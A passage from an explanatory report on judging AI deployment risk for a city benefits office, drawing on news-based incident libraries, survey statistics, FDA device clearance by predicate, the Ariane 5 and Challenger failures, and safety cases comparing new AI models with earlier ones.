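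For the United States, the researchers also compared 7,893 articles from 69 outlets by the outlets' political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Economic, social and environmental harm appeared in 25.7 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets, 40.2 per cent from centre-right ones and 36.7 per cent from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets mentioned malicious use more often than left-wing ones (43.1 against 36.2 per cent), as well as discrimination and toxic content (36.1 against 24.9 per cent).

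The same category could cover very different complaints. In the discrimination category, right-wing outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 of the articles, so their percentages are less certain than those for the other outlets.

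*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries on the negative effects of AI. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles, legal risks and threats to rights in 32.9 per cent, and environmental risks in 1.86 per cent. Harmful content, such as sexual images of children, appeared in 15.6 per cent of articles from the Middle East and 6.2 per cent of those from Asia. Right-wing outlets mentioned threats to humanity's existence more often than left-wing ones (9.1 against 6.8 per cent) and environmental harm less often (0.7 against 2.4 per cent).

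The second study's labels are less reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.60 against human coders, compared with 0.90 in the first study. Both studies cover only English-language articles. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from collecting most of the articles they found. The two samples also come from the same news archive and the same months, so the second study is only partly an independent check on the first.

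Some of the differences in coverage between countries may reflect real differences in risk. South African journalists may write more about economic harm because AI threatens more livelihoods there. The studies measure only coverage, not harm, so they can't show whether this is true. Differences by political leaning are easier to interpret. American outlets on the left and right report on the same country, so at least some of the large difference in their coverage must come from editors' choices.

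### Counts, rates and empty searches

Even a complete list of harms would not show how risky a system is, because calculating the rate of harm also requires the number of uses. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. This could mean that OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous, or only that many people use them. Suppose one translation tool has 40 recorded incidents in ten million uses and another has four in 100,000. The second has a tenth as many incidents but ten times the rate, at 40 per million uses instead of four. The five libraries compared earlier do not record how much each system is used.

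An officer may also search a library and find nothing. The value of that result depends on how likely an empty search would be if the system were dangerous. Suppose 20 cities have used models like the city's for a year, and that a dangerous model would cause one serious wrongful refusal in each. If each refusal has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the library, the chance that none reaches it is 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. An officer who initially thought the model equally likely to be dangerous or safe should lower the probability of danger only from 50 to 45 per cent. If each refusal had a 1 in 2 chance of reaching the library, an empty search would almost rule out danger, since 0.5²⁰ is about one in a million. If no city had used such a model yet, an empty search would give the officer no reason to change the estimate.

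When the number of uses is known, a short calculation called the *rule of three* shows how much a clean record can establish. Suppose each use has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of n uses without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

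p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 uses without harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 uses would have been less than 5 per cent. The probability that the true rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what else the officer knows. A rate of 0.3 per cent can still be too high to ignore, since it could mean 12 wrongful refusals among 4,000 foreign-language claims a year.

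This calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed every harm. If the record catches only a share c of them, the probability that a use leads to a *recorded* harm is c × p, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(c × n)

If a record includes one in ten harms, 1,000 uses without a recorded harm put an upper bound of 3 per cent on the harm rate, or 120 wrongful refusals a year at the benefits office. If the record includes only five in a thousand, as the library's does in the invented table, the bound is 60 per cent, and the absence of recorded harms is almost no evidence of safety.

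Both results assume that the officer knows n and c, and a press-based library provides neither. They also assume that the new uses resemble the old ones, that each harm has the same chance of being caught, and that the uses are independent. The uses are not independent if, for example, the model handles some languages well and fails on every claim in others. In that case, 1,000 claims in only 20 languages amount to 20 tests, and the officer can conclude only that the model probably fails on fewer than about 14 per cent of languages.

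### What an incomplete list does to its reader

An officer who knows that a list is biased may still be unable to allow for it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study of two American newspapers that printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. In related experiments, people's estimates of how often various causes of death occur had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number of deaths the newspapers reported. When the researchers held the true frequencies constant, the correlation rose to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. The newspapers may have influenced readers, or readers' interests may have influenced the newspapers. In either case, *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people could not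 correct these biases even when specifically told to. A notice on a library's front page that its contents are unrepresentative may therefore do little good.

A list can also make readers overlook what it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw a version without three of the named branches, and the instructions warned them that the categories probably did not cover every possibility.

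Students with the full diagram put 7.8 per cent of failures under "all other problems" and 39 per cent under starting system, ignition and mischief together. Students whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8 per cent under "all other problems". They put only about twice 7.8 per cent there, and gave the remaining branches much more weight. Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start.

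Later researchers have repeated the result and argued about its cause. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found a similar bias among hospitality managers judging why a restaurant might fail. The same year, Edward Hirt and John Castellan suggested that people may move the missing causes to another branch rather than forget them. Someone who sees no branch for ignition could reasonably count a bad spark plug under "other engine problems". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirmed that the "all other" branch gets too little weight, and tested this kind of ambiguity against two other explanations: that missing causes do not come to mind, and that people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important.

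Ambiguity probably explains part of the effect, but not why people with the shortened diagram expected fewer failures overall, since moving a spark plug from one branch to another shouldn't change the total. People also tend to judge an event more probable when someone describes it in more detail, a pattern that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built into a theory of probability judgment in 1994. The students who saw the full diagram may therefore have overestimated the failures. The experiments show that the diagram changed people's judgment of the same risk, but not which group was closer to the truth.

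An assessor who reads search results is in a similar position, except that a case library has no branch for "all other problems". If the results for the claims model are all about invented facts and leaked data, the officer may focus on those two harms and give little attention to the risk of an outdated income limit. Trust in the database could make this worse, because it looks official and so seems more complete than a diagram in a psychology experiment.

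Examples can also narrow what people produce, an effect that David Jansson and Steven Smith named *design fixation* in 1991. They gave engineering students design problems and showed half the students a sketch of one solution. For a spill-proof coffee cup, the sketch included a straw and a mouthpiece, which the instructions ruled out. Students who saw it were more likely to put these features in their own designs. In 1993 Smith, Thomas Ward and Jay Schumacher asked people to draw creatures from another planet after seeing examples that all had four legs, antennae and a tail. Their drawings tended to have the same features, even when the researchers told them to make the drawings as different from the examples as possible.

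More specific instructions can work better. In 2005 Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg found that the effect shrank when they told people exactly which features of an example were faulty and told them to avoid those features. Ut Na Sio and colleagues combined many such studies in 2015 and found that examples tended to reduce the range of ideas but could make them more original, especially if the examples were few and unusual.

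An officer who copies a real harm from a library may have learned something useful, unlike a designer who repeats a faulty straw. But the officer may then list only variations on that harm. In the user study of Farsight, people listed more harms after using the tool, which gives some reason for optimism, though the incidents may not have caused the increase.

### When a biased library still helps

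A defender of libraries can reply that assessors' imaginations are biased too. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) provides some evidence for this. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on descriptions of AI systems and their negative effects from 17,590 news articles, then used it to suggest possible harms of other systems. The trained model covered kinds of harm that GPT-4, a much larger model without this training, did not, and its suggestions were of comparable quality. But it did not suggest that people might become alienated or lose control over their own decisions, two harms that academic researchers discuss but that were also missing from the news articles.

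The comparison was between two language models, and newer ones may have fewer gaps than GPT-4. It still fairly illustrates the defender's point, because a skewed collection of real cases added harms that general knowledge had not supplied, though it did not help identify the harms it left out.

Whether the reply holds for a human assessor depends on how reading the library affects the assessor's own ideas. Suppose the officer could think of eight harms unaided, and the library would add four. If the officer still thinks of all eight after reading it, the total is 12. If the officer then thinks of only three, the total is seven, one fewer than without the library. The library is most likely to help people who would otherwise list few harms or none, such as the Google employees who seldom thought about harm while writing prompts, because they have fewer ideas of their own to lose than an experienced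 welfare lawyer does.

The reply also holds up much better for finding harms than for ranking them. One case, however unusual, is enough to put a harm on the list. But an officer who counts cases to decide which harms deserve money and staff will repeat the biases in the record, and may do worse than a colleague who asks caseworkers what goes wrong.

### Better records and better habits

Legislators have begun to require incident reports. The EU's AI Act sets a deadline of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

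These duties help mainly at the third step, when someone knows about a harm and would prefer to keep quiet. They don't help the woman whose refusal nobody recognised as a mistake. California's definition would not cover her case anyway, and the EU's might cover it only if the refusal infringed laws that protect fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues report that some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total. Officials would then have many more reports to read, and other assessors could use those reports only if authorities published them, at least in summary.

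Near misses need different arrangements, because people will not report their own mistakes if they expect punishment. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding them to a public database. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Li and colleagues say that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, is developing a confidential repository of AI incidents, which might persuade more companies to contribute.

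A city can start its own near-miss record. Whenever a caseworker corrects a draft letter, the software could save both versions and ask for the reason. If caseworkers correct 60 mistranslations in 2,000 drafts, the officer has a rate of 3 per cent, which no public library of cases could have supplied. That rate includes only the mistakes that caseworkers caught. If a test with planted errors shows that they catch half, the model probably made about 120 mistakes, and about 60 of them went out in letters. The city would have to promise not to use the record to judge individual caseworkers, or they might stop correcting drafts.

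Assessors can also guard against fixation by listing harms before they search an incident library. The officer could spend an hour making this list alone, ask a caseworker and a welfare lawyer to do the same separately, and only then look for incidents. Their ideas would already be written down, so they wouldn't lose them when they read about chatbots. Marking which harms came from the library would show how much it had added.

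After the search, the officer could go back through the four steps and ask what kinds of harm would not get past each one. At the benefits office, people the city has wrongly refused once may never apply again. Nobody would notice, because they file no appeal and leave no mistaken letter behind, so the officer would have to check whether fewer speakers of some languages apply after the office starts using the model.

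## Past approval or safe use as evidence of safety

The vendor's main argument to the benefits office is that a neighbouring city has used the same model for a year and knows of no wrongful refusal. US regulators have long dealt with similar arguments about medical devices. Since 1976, manufacturers have been able to sell most new devices after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each one is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, which the FDA calls the *predicate*. This route is known as *510(k)*, after a section of the law. The FDA's public files show which predicates most manufacturers cited and which devices they later recalled, so researchers can check how reliable such precedents are as evidence of safety.

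The riskiest devices normally need *premarket approval* instead. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, premarket approval relies on an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness, whereas the 510(k) standard is comparative. Reviewers look at data on the new device, sometimes including clinical data. But *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) points out that clearance means only that the FDA considers the device no less safe and effective than its predicate. Many predicates reached the market through the same kind of comparison with an older device. The oldest were on sale before 1976, when makers did not have to prove that a device was safe. A chain of sound comparisons can therefore lead back to a device whose safety nobody established.

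### Ten small changes

An archived FDA page, *Find a Predicate Device*, lists ten characteristics in which a new device must be equivalent, though not necessarily identical, to its predicate, including intended use, design, materials and energy source. Suppose, for simplicity, that a device has ten equally important attributes and that reviewers accept any new device that shares nine of them with its predicate. Each maker cites the most recent device as its predicate and changes one attribute that nobody has changed before. In the table, capital letters mark the first device's attributes and lowercase letters mark replacements.

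| Device | Attributes | Shared with the device before | Shared with device 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E F G H I J | – | 10 |
| 2 | a B C D E F G H I J | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | a b C D E F G H I J | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | a b c d e F G H I J | 9 | 5 |
| 11 | a b c d e f g h i j | 9 | 0 |

In a chain of eleven devices, each can be 90 per cent like its predicate, the earlier device it was compared with, while the eleventh has nothing in common with the first. This can happen even if the reviewers make no mistake in any single comparison. If each device were exactly the same as its predicate, the eleventh would be the same as the first, but when each is only nearly the same, the differences can add up. Thirty years of safe use of the first device would then be no evidence about the eleventh.

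This is the worst case. If each maker changed one attribute at random, some would change an attribute that an earlier maker had already changed, and the eleventh device would on average keep 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the original attributes. Drift doesn't necessarily make a device dangerous, since some of the changes may be improvements, but the safety of the eleventh device has to be established from evidence about that device.

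*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses the term *predicate creep* for this cycle, in which devices with slightly different materials, power sources or sites in the body receive clearance one after another. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* compared the wording of device documents and found signs that the standard for equivalence has not changed since 2003. This gives some reassurance about individual decisions, but devices can drift even under a constant standard, as they do in the table.

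### Surgical mesh and metal hips

Surgeons implant mesh to support weak tissue, for example in a hernia. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate, but the median number of ancestors was 33, spread over about seven generations. Almost all the devices in the network descended from six meshes that were on sale before 1976. One of these, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and the FDA's public files contain no clinical data on any of these eleven.

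Makers later recalled three of the ancestors because faults in design or materials had seriously and irreversibly harmed patients. Of the 74 new meshes whose predicates were public, 12 (16 per cent) descended from at least one of these three. The three had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, and the new meshes typically cited predicates that were about four and a half years old. A maker can therefore cite a predicate whose record is clean only because its faults have not shown up yet.

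Zargar and Carr counted links of descent between devices, but a descendant may no longer have the feature that made its ancestor fail. The same caution applies to *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval*, which links 32 of 51 recent hip devices to predicates recalled for design faults. Some hip devices have as many as 242 descendants, and in a network that dense, most new devices will have at least one ancestor that failed.

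In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, without a clinical study. Ardaugh and colleagues traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades to three metal hips from before 1976. *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (RAPS, 2013) reports that those three had long since gone out of use because so many patients needed repeat surgery. Their record was a warning, but after a long series of comparisons they served as evidence that the new implant was safe. About 13 per cent of patients with an ASR XL needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled it worldwide in 2010.

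The ASR XL also had what Ardaugh and colleagues call a *split predicate*. Its surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. The benefits office could have the same problem. Suppose one city safely uses a model to summarise claims, and its caseworkers open the file when they write the decision letter. Another city safely uses a model to draft letters from notes that caseworkers make while reading the file. A system that does both jobs has a precedent for each, but it removes both of the steps in which caseworkers read the file.

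### Are devices with recalled predicates recalled more often?

A maker can cite a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA ordered it off the market or a court ruled against it, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one themselves (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Class I recalls are the most serious kind, which the FDA reserves for faults with a high probability of causing serious harm or death.

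*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) found a smaller difference in a much larger sample. The study used software to extract the predicates of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, makers had recalled 11.4 per cent of these devices for Class I faults or less serious Class II faults. The 0.8 per cent of devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled (interval 2.8 to 15.8). Recalls were also somewhat more common among devices that cited many predicates, as one would expect if unusual combinations cause trouble. They were somewhat less common among devices whose newest predicate was fairly old.

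The association in both studies could have several causes. The new device may have inherited its predicate's fault. Some kinds of device may be hard to make safely, so the two devices may have failed for separate reasons. Or one company with poor quality control may have made both. Matching similar devices makes the last two explanations less likely but may not rule them out. A purchaser can treat a recalled predicate as a reason for more testing without knowing the cause, but a manufacturer needs to know it to fix the problem, because redesigning a faulty part will not help much if the main problem is quality control.

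### The defence of the route

The 510(k) route is fast, and most devices cleared through it are never recalled. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, estimated that a 510(k) device had a 12.6 per cent chance of a recall within nine years and a 0.9 per cent chance of a Class I recall. For devices with premarket approval, the figures were 32.0 and 5.8 per cent. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 6.2 per cent of 3,194 devices had been recalled, and 0.3 per cent had a Class I recall.

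Some researchers who have found problems with the 510(k) route still want to keep it. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the study of 35,176 devices, told Medical Xpress in *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) that the process "energizes innovation and competition" but needs more guidance on certain characteristics.

The higher recall rate for devices with premarket approval favours 510(k) less than it seems to. Premarket approval is for devices that are riskier to begin with, such as heart valves, so the higher rate doesn't show that stricter review produces worse devices. Recall rates also leave out faults that nobody has noticed. Still, a clinical trial of every slightly altered syringe would cost a great deal and teach doctors very little. The argument from a predicate is strongest in such cases, where the older device has a long and closely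 watched record and engineers understand what the change will do.

### AI devices and their predicates

Those conditions are harder to meet when the new device learns from data. In 2024 the FDA authorised 168 devices that use machine learning, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), and 159 of them came through 510(k). Their median review took 151 days, compared with 372 days on the *De Novo* route, which is for new kinds of device with no predicate. Part of that gap may exist because unfamiliar devices take longer to review, but the shorter review still gives makers a reason to use a predicate if they can find one.

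More than a third of the predicates, 50 of 141, used no machine learning. An older program that measures an organ by fixed rules may fail in different ways from a neural network that learned to do so from scans, even if both have the same purpose. For instance, the network may do badly on images from a scanner that was rare in its training data, and the older program's record would not reveal this. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, found a similar share of non-AI predicates for 2019 to 2021. They also found that the task the AI performs often changed along the chain, especially in radiology. At that time only a few recalls might have affected the AI components, so they were concerned about what could go wrong rather than harm already done.

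The median predicate in 2024 was 2.2 years old, and the three faulty meshes all stayed on sale for longer than that before their recalls. Faults in AI devices may surface sooner, though. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some of them many times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. The most common reason for a recall was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

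Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall in that study. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, many of which must also have been in that study, and found a less certain association. Makers had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. After adjusting for other differences between the devices, they found a weaker association, with wide uncertainty. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1 per cent, against 2.1 per cent for software alone, so some recalls of "AI devices" may have little to do with AI.

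The causes that manufacturers give for recalls also need careful interpretation. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) attribute 42 per cent of AI device recalls to software design, compared with 7 per cent of all 510(k) recalls. But most medical devices contain little or no software, so a fairer comparison is with recalls of software-related devices, where the share was 32 per cent.

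Neither Ren and colleagues nor Lee, Kramer and colleagues recorded the devices' predicates, so we can't tell from their results whether an AI device with a distant predicate is more likely to fail. The clean records are also weaker evidence than they seem. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). If hardly anyone has measured whether a device helps patients, having no recall mostly shows that it has not failed conspicuously.

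### Software that had worked on Ariane 4

A long and genuine safety record can also mislead if it depends on a condition that nobody has written down. On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its navigation units ran nearly the same software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened.

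Part of the Ariane 5 software aligned the navigation unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement, meant to let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

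During those 40 seconds the software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a format with a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit. The unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any software error. The backup unit, which ran the same program, had shut down for the same reason 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

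The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected because they believed those were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For the velocity value, that was true on Ariane 4's flight path. The flight record showed only that the software worked as long as horizontal velocity stayed low in the first 40 seconds, a condition every Ariane 4 flight had met. A hundred more such flights would not have tested what happened at higher speeds.

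The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation unit's requirements, so the supplier never tested the unit on that trajectory. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. It also thought that the maker of every critical device should have to declare the device's operating limits.

The neighbouring city's year of safe use could depend on a condition of this kind. Perhaps its website rejects uploads longer than 20 pages, and nobody there has thought about it. The benefits office accepts longer files, and a self-employed claimant may send in 90 pages of bank statements. If the model ignores everything after page 30, the neighbour could not have found out, however many claims it processed. The officer can ask the vendor for the model's declared limits and then try the longest, oldest and messiest claims in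 the archive.

### Challenger and the anomalies that NASA survived

Ariane 4's record contained no sign of the fault, but NASA's space shuttle repeatedly showed signs of trouble, which managers gradually came to find reassuring.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights, especially in cold weather, hot gas got past the first ring in a joint, which the design did not allow for, but the second ring held. "The first time it happened, they accepted it," the sociologist Diane Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons From the Challenger Tragedy*. Engineers tested the joint and thought they understood the problem, and the next launch went well. A few launches later, gas got past the first ring again. The repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia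 Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. On 28 January 1986, after a very cold night, a joint failed completely. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*. After each anomaly, engineers reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and what they accepted became the standard for judging the next anomaly. The drift is the same as in the ten-attribute example, except that here a single quantity, the amount of seal damage, moved a little further each time from what the design allowed.

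Fault tree analysis helps to show what was wrong with the inference. The shuttle was destroyed because the first and second rings both failed. On every earlier flight where gas passed the first ring, one of those two failures had already happened. Such a flight was some evidence that the second ring could hold in those conditions, and strong evidence that the first was unreliable. Anyone who recorded it only as a safe return left out the evidence about the first ring.

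Better record-keeping would not have been enough. Allan McDonald, an engineer who worked on the boosters, told Retro Report that NASA kept very good records of anomalies and that the problem was how many there were. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that anomalies turned up on many parts on every mission, so damage to an O-ring did not stand out as a signal of danger. The same was true of the foam that broke off the fuel tank and led to the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers warned about the cold but lacked the data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly. After so many safe returns, those who wanted to wait had to prove their case.

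The benefits office could drift in this way by gradually accepting a higher rate of corrections to the model's letters. Suppose caseworkers correct 3 per cent of the letters in the first quarter, 4 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in the third, and no wrongful refusal comes to light. Each figure looks tolerable compared with the previous one. The city could decide before the launch to stop and investigate if the rate reaches 5 per cent. If managers later want to raise that limit, they should need new evidence that caseworkers catch the mistakes. Another quarter without complaints would not be enough, because NASA was reassured by the same kind of evidence.

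### Comparing a new AI model with the last one

AI developers release new models every few months and can always compare the latest with the one before. Such comparisons often form part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often lack a fixed standard of correct behaviour to test against, so they argue that a system is "no worse than baseline". The baseline is often a system or human practice that, like a surgical mesh from before 1976, nobody formally certified.

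A developer may argue that a new model is little more capable than its predecessor. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it reported that the model was not "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4, so its safety policy did not require another full round of evaluations for dangerous capabilities. It ran some automated tests anyway. Written out, an argument of this type has five premises:

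1. The predecessor's risk was acceptable.
2. The tests cover the abilities that could do harm, and they bring out what each model can really do.
3. The new model scores only slightly higher on them.
4. A slightly higher score means only slightly more risk.
5. The new model behaves at least as well, and people will use it with the same tools, permissions and safeguards.

The first premise needs a thorough assessment of the predecessor, because its release alone proves little. For the second and third, skilled testers should have the tools and time that a determined misuser would have. A test can't reveal a difference between the two models if both score close to 100 per cent on it. The fifth premise needs separate tests of how the model behaves and a list of every change in how people can use it.

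The fourth premise is easy to overlook. Suppose a harmful task has 50 steps, and the old model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time and the new one 95 per cent. If a single mistake ruins the attempt, the old model succeeds about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰) and the new one about 7.7 per cent (0.95⁵⁰). The modest gain on each step makes success about 15 times as likely. Developers can test for this by having both models attempt whole tasks.

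A developer may also argue that the predecessor did no serious harm. This supports safety only if people used the old model in ways that could have led to harm, and someone would have noticed the harm and traced it to the model. Even if every harm would have been noticed, the rule of three limits what the record can establish. The developer also has to explain why no harm occurred. If the old model could have helped with a cyberattack and reliably refused, its record is some evidence about a successor with similar training. If it was not capable enough to help, its record resembles Ariane 4's, and a more capable successor may lack the limitation that kept the old model safe. Evidence for the first explanation would include logs of real requests that the old model refused, and tests showing that it could have carried them out.

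Long chains of comparisons are as risky for AI models as for hip implants. Suppose each of ten releases does 10 per cent more harm than the last, a difference too small for the developer's tests to detect. The tenth would do 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as much harm as the model at the start. Anthropic's policy at the time of Opus 4.1 partly guarded against this. Anthropic compared a new model with the last one to go through a full evaluation, even if other models had come out in between, and the policy required another full evaluation once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. This keeps the chain short, provided the full evaluations are sound.

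The benefits office may be part of such a chain without knowing it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that many applications depend on language models that an outside company can update without the application owner's control. The city's contract could require the vendor to announce each update and let the officer test it on old claims first. But comparing each version only with the one before would be risky and expensive. If the current version badly misreads one claim in 200, the officer would need more than 300,000 claims per version to have a good chance of detecting a 10 per cent rise in that rate. About 2,000 claims would usually be enough to show that such a version is still below a fixed limit of one in 100, and that limit would stay the same however many updates the vendor made.

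## Choosing between one case, several cases and a statistical class

The benefits officer now has several source cases, and they support different conclusions. The Dutch childcare scandal and Robodebt are warnings, while the neighbouring city's quiet year is reassuring. The officer could follow the closest case, or rate several cases for similarity and combine them. The officer could also count how often harm occurred in a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one.

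Relying on one case is quick, but it can end the search for other cases too early. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Officials thought Milford Haven, a port in Wales, was the most comparable site, and did not look for others. Two researchers later objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

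People also neglect cases they already know. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and ignore the statistics of the past. Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school course on decision making, whose members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague on the team, who had long experience of such projects, how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

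### Asking experts to list and rate their analogies

Green and Armstrong developed a procedure for this kind of question called *structured analogies*. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, notes how each resembles the new case and differs from it, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each past case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. An administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule. In the main test, the rule was to forecast the outcome matched to the case the expert had rated most similar.

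The test used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. The researchers disguised conflicts that experts might recognise, and listed three to six possible outcomes for each of the eight. One expert compared the takeover bid with a bank takeover (similarity 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). Because the bank takeover had the highest rating, the forecast under the rule was that the bid would end the same way, at about the price first offered.

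| Basis of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after rating their analogies | 42% |
| Each expert's closest analogy | 46% |
| All the analogies combined, by four different rules | 39–40% |

The fixed rule did better than the experts partly because some experts ignored their own analogies. They made 22 forecasts that contradicted the analogies they had listed. Those forecasts were right 25 per cent of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

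Experts who thought of two or more analogies produced forecasts that were 56 per cent accurate, compared with 38 per cent for those who thought of one. Each forecast came from the closest case alone, and rules that combined all the analogies did six or seven points worse. Perhaps people who can recall several cases have a better one to choose from, or simply know more about the subject. The result supports listing many cases before picking one, but not averaging them, although the gap is too small across eight conflicts to rule averaging out.

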